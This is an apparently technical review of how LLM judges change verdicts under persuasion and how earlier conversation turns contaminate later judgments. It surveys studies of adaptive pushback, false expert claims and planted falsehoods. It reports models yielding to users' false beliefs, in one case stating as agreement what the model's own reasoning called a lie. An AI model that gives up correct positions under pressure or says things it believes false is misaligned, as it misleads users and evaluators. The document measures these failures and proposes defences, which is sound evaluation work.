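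The reversal rate was 19.4% in the further test, rather than 49%, partly because about half of the challenges in that test favoured the answer the judge had already chosen, which gave it no reason to change its verdict. If judges had reversed 49% of the verdicts that a challenge opposed and none of the others, the overall rate would have been about 24%.

Verdicts did not move strongly towards the answer the challenge favoured. The published figures imply that judges reversed about 18% of verdicts when the challenge opposed them and about 21% when it agreed with them. Judges in this test seem to have reacted to being challenged rather than to which answer the challenge favoured. The message that experts disagree may have led them to reverse a verdict even when it went on to name their own choice.

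Dilution also can't explain why opposition reversed 49% of verdicts in one test and about 18% in the other. The prompts or the runs must have differed in some other way. Agreement with people before any challenge also differed, at 67% and 63.7%. The 49% reversal rate is the natural one to cite as a warning about panels whose critic objects to every verdict, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

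### Working the robustness score

Dutta and Moharir combine their measurements in an Evaluation Robustness Score:

ERS = 1 − (0.5 × PS + 0.5 × DS).

PS (persuasion susceptibility) is the share of verdicts that reverse. DS (directional steering) is the rise in the share of verdicts for the favoured answer, compared with a neutral request, and counts as 0 if the share falls. When the favoured answer was independent of the first verdict,

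ERS = 1 − (0.5 × 0.194 + 0.5 × 0) = 0.903.

When the challenge always favoured the rejected answer, every reversal was also a move towards the favoured answer. No judge had chosen that answer after a neutral request, so DS was 0.49 as well:

ERS = 1 − (0.5 × 0.49 + 0.5 × 0.49) = 0.51.

The score therefore counts each reversal twice in one test and effectively halves it in the other. With balanced targets, a judge that reversed every verdict would score about 0.5, because half of its reversals would be towards the favoured answer and half away from it. An evaluator learns more from looking at PS and DS separately, along with the shares of right and wrong verdicts that the judge reversed.

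### Does authority sway judges?

Claims about expert disagreement were the most effective challenges in both of Dutta and Moharir's tests. They reversed 74% of verdicts when they always opposed the judge, and 31.7% when the verdict they argued for was chosen independently of the judge's. When challenges are made in sequence, the result depends partly on when they stop. In a sequence of challenges, 10.2% of verdicts differed from the original after an expression of doubt, 39.0% after the appeal to experts and 18.6% after an argument from evidence.

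Newer models don't show the same weakness consistently. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) pushed eight models towards a given answer over three turns, using the same core wording each time and varying only the sentence before it. The models adopted the answer in 15.0% of conversations that used plain repetition, and slightly less often in those that used emotional appeals or fallacies such as appeals to authority.

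*Jagged Judges* (2026), a Meta study of nine models acting as judges, found that an appeal to expert authority was about as effective at changing a verdict as mild doubt. A false claim that three independent reviewers all disagreed had the strongest immediate effect. This matters for panels, where judges routinely see each other's views and may give disagreement too much weight.

### Current models under sustained pressure

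A test with only a few turns of scripted pushback can overstate how firmly a model holds its position. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had one model play a mistaken user who never backs down and adapts each challenge to the previous reply, for up to 25 turns. A judge scored every reply from 4 (firmly holds the correct position) to 0 (asserts the user's false belief). The table shows how many conversations had reached 0 by each point.

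| Model | False beliefs: turn 5 | False beliefs: turn 25 | Stereotypes: turn 5 | Stereotypes: turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |

The figures for false beliefs include the 2 to 8% of cases in which the model didn't know the correct position at the start. Each conversation also ended at the first collapse, so a model had no chance to recover and the collapse rate couldn't fall over time. Even so, adaptive pressure was clearly more effective than a script. By turn 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro had collapsed in 50% of the adaptive conversations and 20% of the scripted ones.

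A weaker reply followed 44.3% of the turns that used emotional appeals, compared with 21.6% of those that used plain disagreement. But the simulated user chose its own tactics and may have turned to emotion when the model was already wavering. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* fixed the tactic in advance and found no such advantage for emotional appeals.

*Jagged Judges* applied similar pressure to verdicts on tasks such as deciding whether a text is toxic or whether a model wrote it. Repetition and trivial changes to the prompt altered 2 to 9% of verdicts, depending on the judge. Over ten turns, a persuader that adapted its arguments changed 62 to 91%, depending on the task. About half of the original verdicts still stood at the tenth turn, so some judges had apparently changed their verdicts and then changed back. The researchers picked items on which judges were likely to be uncertain, so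 verdicts on ordinary items should change less often.

They also found that far more changes moved away from the correct label than towards it. This is partly due to the design, as in Dutta and Moharir's test. If every challenge opposes the first verdict and most first verdicts are right, most changes will be for the worse.

### Reasoning that ends in the wrong verdict

Models sometimes concede because they can't check a claim. On the hardest logic puzzles in *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, models adopted the wrong answer in 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't solve and 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could. For the two models tested at maximum reasoning, concession rates on these puzzles fell from 19.2% and 12.5% to zero.

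The results in *Jagged Judges* also suggest that judges are more stable with reasoning turned on. Only three of the nine judges used reasoning, yet one of them was the most stable judge on 13 of the 14 tasks. On the yes-or-no toxicity task, Grok 4.1 kept 91.7% of its verdicts on average with reasoning and 57.3% without it.

More reasoning can't help a model that works out the right answer and then gives a different one. When Tang and colleagues checked the written reasoning at the point where models gave in, the correct position was still there in 50 to 89% of cases. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro had correctly explained that traffic lights detect cars by sensing metal, not weight. At turn 12 it agreed with the user that they weigh cars, although in its reasoning it called this agreement a lie. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) describes the same pattern in multiple-choice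 questions. Simply counting changed answers doesn't reveal this pattern. An evaluator with access to a judge's reasoning can at least check whether the verdict follows from it.

### Scoring justified corrections

In SPINE the user is always wrong, so it is always a fault for the model to give in. Other tests can't assume the user is wrong, so counting changed answers will penalise models for accepting valid corrections. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) has one rule that a model should not abandon a supported position because of insistence, distress or status alone, and another that it should change its position in response to new facts or reasons.

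In the running example, a team lead suspects that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose, and the model answers that the missed deadline doesn't prove intent. If the team lead replies "I need you to take my side", the model should keep its verdict. If the team lead provides a verified message in which the colleague admits to missing the deadline on purpose, the model should change its verdict, and repeating that intent is unproven would be a failure.

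Pulipaka and colleagues tested whether counting changes of side penalizes justified ones. They used the method of SYCON Bench, an earlier test that counts such changes, to score 55 conversations in which the user brings valid new evidence. It recorded a change in 25 conversations, and the FIGS judge found nothing wrong in 14 of these. They also reran SycEval, which labels any change between a right and a wrong answer as sycophancy. Among 20 cases that SycEval had flagged and the FIGS judge had cleared, nine were valid corrections. In the other 11, the model had held firm but SycEval's grader had misread its reply.

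On the full benchmark, eight current models broke the rule against yielding to pressure in 14 to 46% of the relevant scenarios, but none broke the rule about updating on new evidence. Current models therefore seem much more likely to yield to pressure than to ignore new evidence, although the scenarios with new evidence may have been too easy. An instruction to put accuracy first reduced the average rate of yielding from 33% to 5%, and the models still never broke the rule about new evidence. The same instruction made models colder towards distressed users, which is a serious problem in a chatbot but a minor one in a judge whose output is read only by a program.

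### What a changed verdict tells an evaluator

A changed verdict is not by itself evidence that the questioning found an error. In Dutta and Moharir's test with opposing challenges, 32% of all first verdicts disagreed with the human choice, compared with 36% of the first verdicts that were later reversed. A reversal was therefore almost no help in identifying wrong first verdicts.

When a judge changes its verdict, its new explanation may not show whether it had a good reason to. Dutta and Moharir found that the new explanations shared few words with the original ones and took this as a sign that judges were inventing reasons afterwards. But a judge that had found a real mistake would also need new words to describe it.

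One way to test whether a judge has good reason to change its verdicts is to make the same challenge to verdicts known to be right. If the judge abandons these nearly as often as wrong ones, the challenge is making it capitulate. Dutta and Moharir also suggest requiring a judge to name a substantive error before changing its verdict, though they have not tested this. In the shop example, the judge would have to write that the cut is 20% of 120, which a calculator can confirm. If a calculator can't confirm the claim, a second judge could check it in a fresh prompt, without seeing the argument that led to it.

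The program that runs the conversation can also cause a verdict to change. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) found in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that structured debate could change many decisions, but warned that nobody can attribute those changes to the discussion without a log of how the program extracted each verdict and what it did when extraction failed. Verdicts can also change without any challenge.

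### The judge that never moves

Questioning a judge that never changes its verdict wastes money, because it can't make the judge more accurate. But such a judge may still be better than one that too often changes right verdicts to wrong ones. At the rates Dutta and Moharir measured with opposing challenges, a challenge improves accuracy only if fewer than about 55% of the first verdicts are right.

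Firmness under challenge is a poor goal on its own. *Geometric Parrots* (2026) challenged models' answers to questions about images. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave way to false assertions least often, but it also corrected its own errors least often. Grok 4.6 was almost as firm and corrected many more of its errors. A test that counted only changes from right answers to wrong ones would not have shown this difference. Firmness also varies with the task. In FIGS, Gemini 3.8 Flash was the most sycophantic of the eight models.

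Training a judge to resist pressure could also make it less likely to make useful updates. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* found that giving way to users and updating usefully rely on partly overlapping model components, so suppressing one may weaken the other. The FIGS results with the accuracy instruction are more encouraging, but they come from scenarios in which no model had ever failed to update.

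An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by having the judge read the arguments before giving a verdict, as in a debate. The judge then has no earlier verdict to give up, though a persuasive advocate can still mislead it. If the judge has already given a verdict, the evaluator can keep that verdict, show a fresh judge the case for each side in one prompt, and send the item to a person if the two verdicts differ.

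## Context contamination across turns

Everything earlier in a prompt can affect what a language model writes next, so a judge's verdict may change even if nobody challenges it. When the earlier turns have no bearing on the quality of the answer, the resulting shift is context contamination. To measure it, an evaluator compares the verdict given with the history, H, to the verdict given in a fresh context that holds only the question and the answer:

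contamination = J(x, y, H) − J(x, y).

Because a judge's output is partly random, each term should be an average over several runs. If a judge accepts the short answer about the shop in 9 of 10 fresh runs but only 6 of 10 runs after rejecting ten unrelated answers, the contamination is −0.3.

The subtraction gives the effect of any history, including a correct calculation that rightly changes the verdict. This effect counts as contamination only if H is irrelevant, and the surest way to know that is to assign histories at random.

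Carry-over between items occurs when a judge grades many answers in one conversation and earlier answers affect how it grades later ones. Carry-over within an item occurs when an early verdict, a stated score, a false premise or a model's own mistake affects a later judgment of the same answer. Carry-over within an item is harder to measure because turns about the answer can also contain real evidence.

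### Earlier items that set the scale

Suppose a judge scores essays from 1 to 5 and starts out too strict. After ten essays, its scores settle at the level a teacher would give. It then gives the eleventh essay a 4, although it would have given it a 3 in a fresh context. The formula records a shift of one point, but the new score is fairer. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) notes that seeing earlier scores can also help human raters calibrate when individual ratings are noisy.

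The ten earlier essays give the judge information about the scale, though not about the eleventh essay. To separate adjustment to the scale from contamination, the evaluator can replace the ten with others from the same pile. If the eleventh still gets a 4, the judge has adjusted to the scale, and any essay in that position would have benefited. If it drops to a 3 because the new ten happen to be better, the score is partly contaminated, since it depends on which essays came before.

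In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) show how large this second part can be in refund and claims decisions. They gave models a written policy, a request and three past cases, using 65 requests that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved in some runs and denied in others. When the past cases were near-copies of the request, shown without their decisions, the model approved the request 26.2 percentage points less often if all three cases deserved approval than if all three deserved denial. A request that slightly exceeds a limit may look worse beside three that meet it.

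The decisions recorded for the past cases had the opposite effect. Switching all three from "deny" to "approve" raised approval by 41.7 points. When the past cases were near-copies of a different request under the same policy, the recorded decisions changed approval by only 9 points, but the facts still changed it by 22.

If the effect of the facts were useful calibration, it should mainly have lowered approval of requests that deserved denial. Among the 40 requests that human annotators judged, the facts lowered approval about as much for those the annotators would approve (24.6 points) as for those they would deny (23.3 points). The sample was small, though, and the true difference could be as large as 25 points in either direction.

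A batch of unrelated answers is closer to the setup with a different request. Comparison with several good earlier answers may therefore hurt an answer more than their favourable verdicts help it.

### A run of yes or no verdicts

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), a single-author preprint, reports the largest experiment on carry-over between items, with 84,088 calls to 12 models from five providers. The models answered yes-or-no questions about whether code was ready for use, whether a forum comment was appropriate and whether a meal was healthy. They judged each of 63 test items both in a fresh conversation and after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier items with their verdicts. The earlier verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split, and each condition ran ten times.

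Temkit reports an average shift of about five percentage points and describes it as a pull towards the history's prevailing answer, with an added drift towards "no". But the headline bias score is −0.054, which suggests a different reading under the preprint's own definition. The score is the change in the share of one target answer, compared with a fresh context. The target is "yes" after a mostly-yes history and "no" after the other two histories, so a positive score after a skewed history means that the model conformed. The negative headline score means that, on average, the target answer became less common.

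| History | Answer the score tracks | Bias score | Change in the share of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly "no" | No | −0.113 | +11.3 points |
| Evenly split | No | −0.101 | +10.1 points |
| Mostly "yes" | Yes | +0.053 | +5.3 points |

By this definition, all three histories made the models say "yes" more often. The raw counts that Temkit prints show the same increase. In a fresh context, GPT-4.1 Nano rejected the comment "This company is terrible and their CEO should be ashamed" in all ten runs, but after ten mostly "no" verdicts it accepted the comment in all ten. On the code questions, the probability of "yes" as the first word was 0.13 in a fresh context and rose after both kinds of skewed history.

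The headline figure of five points is roughly the average of −11.3, −10.1 and +5.3, which mixes changes in "no" with changes in "yes". The three average about 9 points if they are all counted as changes in "yes". The mostly-yes history also raised the share of "yes" by 6 points less than the mostly-no history did, so the models leaned slightly away from the prevailing answer. Yao and colleagues' results would predict this, because Temkit's mostly-yes histories consisted largely of good items.

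The shift may even have made the verdicts more accurate. Temkit also compared items whose correct answer matched the history's prevailing answer with items whose correct answer opposed it. The score was +0.055 for the first group and −0.116 for the second, and by the score's definition both are moves towards the answer Temkit had marked as correct. The histories contained only correct verdicts, so they could have served as worked examples for a judge that was too strict without them. However, Temkit marked every borderline item as "yes" for convenience, which makes any shift towards "yes" look more accurate.

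A model's most common answer changed in 15.3% of combinations of model, item and history. Chance probably explains few of these changes, because in about 88% of the combinations that Temkit could classify, the model had given the same answer in every usable fresh run. The average score was about three times as far from zero on items where a model was most uncertain (−0.135) as on items where its answer never varied (−0.041).

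The average was the same after 5 turns as after 50, and Temkit did not test shorter histories. In a separate test, however, Llama 3.2 3B's first-word probabilities continued to shift between 5 and 50 turns.

Temkit also found that five turns with mostly "no" verdicts had the same effect at the start, at the end or scattered through a history of 50, with scores between −0.36 and −0.39 on code questions. But the other 45 turns were evenly split, and a fully balanced history of 50 turns gave the same two models an average score of −0.375, so the five skewed turns may have had no effect wherever they were placed. When Temkit replaced the balanced verdicts with 50 factual questions and answers, the score moved closer to zero, from −0.30 to −0.05 for GPT-4.1 Nano and from −0.45 to −0.18 for Llama. Most of the effect therefore came from the earlier verdicts rather than the extra text.

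The size of the effect is less certain than the number of calls suggests. About 7% of replies gave no clear yes or no, and these were more common in fresh contexts (9.7%) than after a history (6 to 7%). The standardised effect (the average score divided by its standard deviation) was −0.17. Filling in the unclear replies in the two most extreme ways changes it to −0.025 or −0.32. Neither extreme is likely, but −0.025 is close to no effect.

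### An earlier score for the same answer

Kapetanovic and colleagues tested carry-over within an item by showing judges a made-up earlier score. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. In one condition, the prompt contained only the task, the text and the criteria. In another, it also said that the text was a revision and gave an attempt number and a "prior score", drawn at random between 0 and 3.99 so that it was unrelated to the text's quality.

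The extra lines lowered the average score for seven of the eight models. The average fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's pass rate dropped by 22 percentage points and GPT-4.1's by 14. A closer look at some of the models found that adding the lines mattered much more than which score they contained. The lines may have mainly signaled that the text had already failed once. Every prior score was below the pass mark, so the experiment didn't test whether a high one would have raised the ratings.

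On a company's classification data with human labels, showing the model an earlier wrong label prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made. It also changed 10% of correct labels to the wrong label shown.

A false opinion can still sway a judge that has access to the evidence. In one case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge with access to a database confirmed that all 200 rows had moved to their new location. It scored the work 0.99 when it saw no earlier opinion, but gave it 0.70 and a failing verdict after seeing a false note from a pre-screening "expert".

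A judge's explanation may not reveal the influence either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached invented labels to answers, for example to say who wrote them or when. The labels shifted verdicts, but the judges' explanations never mentioned them.

### Planted false statements

*Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas et al., 2026) measures how often models treat a false statement as true after it is planted in a conversation. The experiment used ten facts from mathematics, physics, history, chemistry and geography. Each conversation had 15 turns. The first four established the correct fact, and the fifth introduced the falsehood in one of five forms. Each combination of fact and form was run ten times on each of three models, for a total of 22,500 turns.

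| Form of the falsehood | Where it was placed | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GLM-4.5-Air |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own earlier reply | Rewritten history | 0.1% | 2.5% |
| A reasoned argument | Current prompt | 3.6% | 5.6% |
| A paper cited by the user | Current prompt | 23.5% | 8.0% |
| A "verified" retrieved source | Current prompt | 68.2% | 15.8% |
| An instruction to treat it as true | Current prompt | 94.0% | 84.2% |

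Each percentage is the share of all turns, from the fifth onwards, in which the model affirmed the falsehood or built on it. GPT-5.4 Mini never did either.

Only the first row tests a falsified history, and there the models almost always rejected the falsehood. The other four forms began as claims or orders in the current message, so the initial response to them is closer to capitulation than to context contamination. They then became part of the history, and the later turns show how long their influence lasted. Gemini never returned to the truth in 26% of its affected conversations, compared with 5.5% for GLM. When a model did return, it later went back to the falsehood more than 80% of the time, so one correction is weak evidence that a model has dropped a false premise.

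The ten facts also included some very easy ones, such as 1 + 1 = 2. Candidate answers that need a judge are usually less certain, and Temkit's results suggest that uncertain items shift more. The study has many turns but only 50 distinct combinations of fact and framing for each model. The main runs used a temperature of zero, so the ten runs of each combination were probably nearly identical.

### Removing a model's earlier replies

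A model's own earlier replies can mislead it even when no one has planted a falsehood. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) took 350 real conversations of 5 to 10 rounds and had four models write new replies with different amounts of history. A GPT-5 judge compared each reply with one written from the full history. The judge agreed with one of the researchers on quality in 74 of the 80 comparisons checked.

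Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary kept quality comparable for three of the four models, as did keeping only the last exchange. Removing the model's earlier replies but keeping the user's messages did so for only one model, and deleting everything before the current message did so for none. "Comparable" is a loose standard here, because it allows a gap of up to 10 percentage points between the confidence intervals of the two win rates.

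Huang and colleagues also had Claude Haiku 4.5 look for errors or habits that GPT-5.2 had carried over from earlier replies. It flagged 104 of 729 turns (14.3%). In one typical error, GPT-5.2 reused a setting from earlier code after the user had asked for a different method. For the flagged turns in the three most common categories, the researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and generated the turns again. None of the new replies was flagged.

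They take this as evidence that the content of earlier replies causes the problem, not the length of the history. That is plausible, but they reran only flagged turns, and some flags would probably have disappeared in a rerun even with the original history. An annotator also can't recognise a carried-over error if the reply it came from is no longer there.

A test on 103 maths problems with known answers supports the same conclusion. The user revealed each problem piece by piece, and the models' accuracy partly recovered when they could not see their earlier attempts. In one kind of failure, a model invented a detail early on, and that detail persisted until it led to a wrong final answer. An interviewer that adds information between attempts creates similar conditions.

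The judge's prompt has to include the examinee's replies because they are the evidence. Evaluators can still keep the examinee from seeing its earlier replies by asking each checking question in a fresh context, as in Chain-of-Verification.

### One false statement in three rounds

Suppose a model has correctly answered "4% lower", and an examiner then questions it for three rounds. In the first round, the model mistakenly takes 20% of the original price instead of the raised one. The table shows an invented version of the conversation.

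| Round | Question | Reply with the history | Reply in a fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How much does the cut take off the price of 120? | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | What is the final price? | 100 | 96 |
| 3 | How does that compare with the original price? | It is the same | It is 4% lower |

When the model can see the earlier turns, it subtracts the mistaken 20 from 120 in its second reply and compares the result with 100 in its third. The judge then reads three replies that agree with one another and contradict the candidate answer. When each reply is written in a fresh context containing the full question about the shop, the model makes the same mistake only in the first reply, and the other two support the candidate answer.

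In the invented example from cross-examination, one contradiction lowered the probability that a claim was true from 70% to 44%. At the same rates, a judge that treats all three replies here as independent contradictions would lower it to 8%. The second and third replies only repeat the effect of the first slip, so the fall from 44% to 8% is due to contamination.

The error can spread further if the judge rejects the answer and passes a score of 2 out of 10 to a second judge. That judge receives a low score that could influence its own, with nothing to show that the score rests on one multiplication error.

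### Remedies and what they cost

Judging each item in a fresh context prevents any carry-over between items. Temkit recommends this, but warns that it costs more because it gives up caching, in which a provider charges less for text it has recently processed. Whether it costs more depends on how the evaluator arranges the prompts. Suppose the instructions take 1,000 tokens, each of 50 answers takes 500 and each verdict takes 50. Fifty fresh prompts contain 75,000 tokens. If the judge instead receives the answers one at a time in a single conversation, it reads about 750,000 tokens, because every call includes everything before it. Caching cuts the cost of the long conversation, but it can also cover the shared instructions in the fresh prompts. Fresh contexts are clearly more expensive only when the alternative is to ask for all 50 verdicts at once in a single prompt, which takes 26,000 tokens.

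The more serious drawback is that a fresh judge has no earlier items to learn the scale from. An evaluator can compensate by starting every prompt with the same few examples, with scores that people have checked. The examples may still shift the scores, but every answer is compared with the same ones. They should not closely resemble any one answer, since Yao and colleagues found that near-copies had the strongest pull.

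Recording each judge's verdict before a discussion takes almost no extra work, because the panel produces those verdicts anyway. The record doesn't prevent contamination during the discussion, but it preserves what each judge decided beforehand. It should stay out of the prompt, where it would become another prior score.

A final judge that sees the evidence but not the earlier verdicts avoids the effect that Kapetanovic and colleagues measured. This takes at least one extra call, and evidence and verdicts can be hard to separate. "The cut takes off 24" is evidence, "I gave this a 2" is a verdict, and "the answer fails because it misreads the cut" is both. Hiding the verdicts also loses some useful information, because a competent judge's score, unlike a random one, is evidence about an answer. When judges on a panel revise their own scores, hiding the numbers can make matters worse, as it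 did in Song and colleagues' experiment.

Interleaving good and bad items takes fewer resources, but the evidence for it is weak. Temkit had three models judge 21 items in one conversation, either with the good items first or with good and bad mixed. The share of "no" verdicts rose from 7% to 100% in the sorted order and showed no such trend in the mixed one. But Temkit acknowledges in an appendix that an accurate judge would also say "no" more often once the bad items arrived. The average shift from verdicts given in fresh conversations was larger in the mixed order (−0.116) than in the sorted one (−0.015). Interleaving also requires a good guess at which items deserve a "yes", which the evaluation is supposed to find out. A random order requires no such guess, and judging each item in several random orders averages out some of the luck of the order.

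Telling the judge to ignore earlier scores takes even fewer resources. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test of one model on one scoring task, neither that warning nor step-by-step reasoning reduced the effect. The warning did improve accuracy on the company's classification data, so it may be worth trying where a fresh context is impractical.

### The history-replacement test

An evaluator can test whether history affects a particular judge by having it score the same answers with their histories from the real evaluation, with histories shuffled so that each answer gets another's, and with no history. The judge, instructions and settings stay the same. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) explains that the answers must stay fixed because, in a system of several models, the same messages can change both the revised answer and the judge's rating of it.

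The total effect then splits into two parts:

true − empty = (shuffled − empty) + (true − shuffled).

Earlier turns can affect a model's answer both because there is a history at all and because of what that history contains. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs, 2026) separates these effects in a test of whether a biased message from a user makes a model's decisions more biased. It compares no message, a neutral message and a biased one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the neutral message raised the measured bias by 0.086, and replacing it with the biased one lowered the bias by 0.035. For GPT-4o, the two effects were +0.019 and −0.020, so comparing only the biased message with no message would have shown almost no change.

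The evaluator has to compare verdicts answer by answer, because averages can hide contamination. If the original order was random, the true histories are random too, so the average score will be about the same with true and shuffled histories even if individual verdicts depend heavily on what came before. The evaluator should also judge each answer twice with an empty history to see how many verdicts change by chance.

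Suppose 8 of 200 verdicts differ between the two empty runs. With the true history, 32 verdicts differ from those in the first empty run: 24 change from accept to reject and 8 change the other way. The acceptance rate falls by only 8 points, but the history has changed roughly 24 more verdicts than chance would, or 12%. If changes in both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time.

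If the items in a batch are separate, the evaluator can avoid contamination by judging each one in a fresh context. In a debate or an interview, the earlier turns contain evidence about the answer, so they should change some judgments. The evaluator therefore needs a sample with known answers to measure the transcript's repair rate (how often it corrects a wrong judgment) and damage rate (how often it overturns a correct one). Rerunning the transcript without the earlier scores and verdicts shows how much they contributed to each rate.
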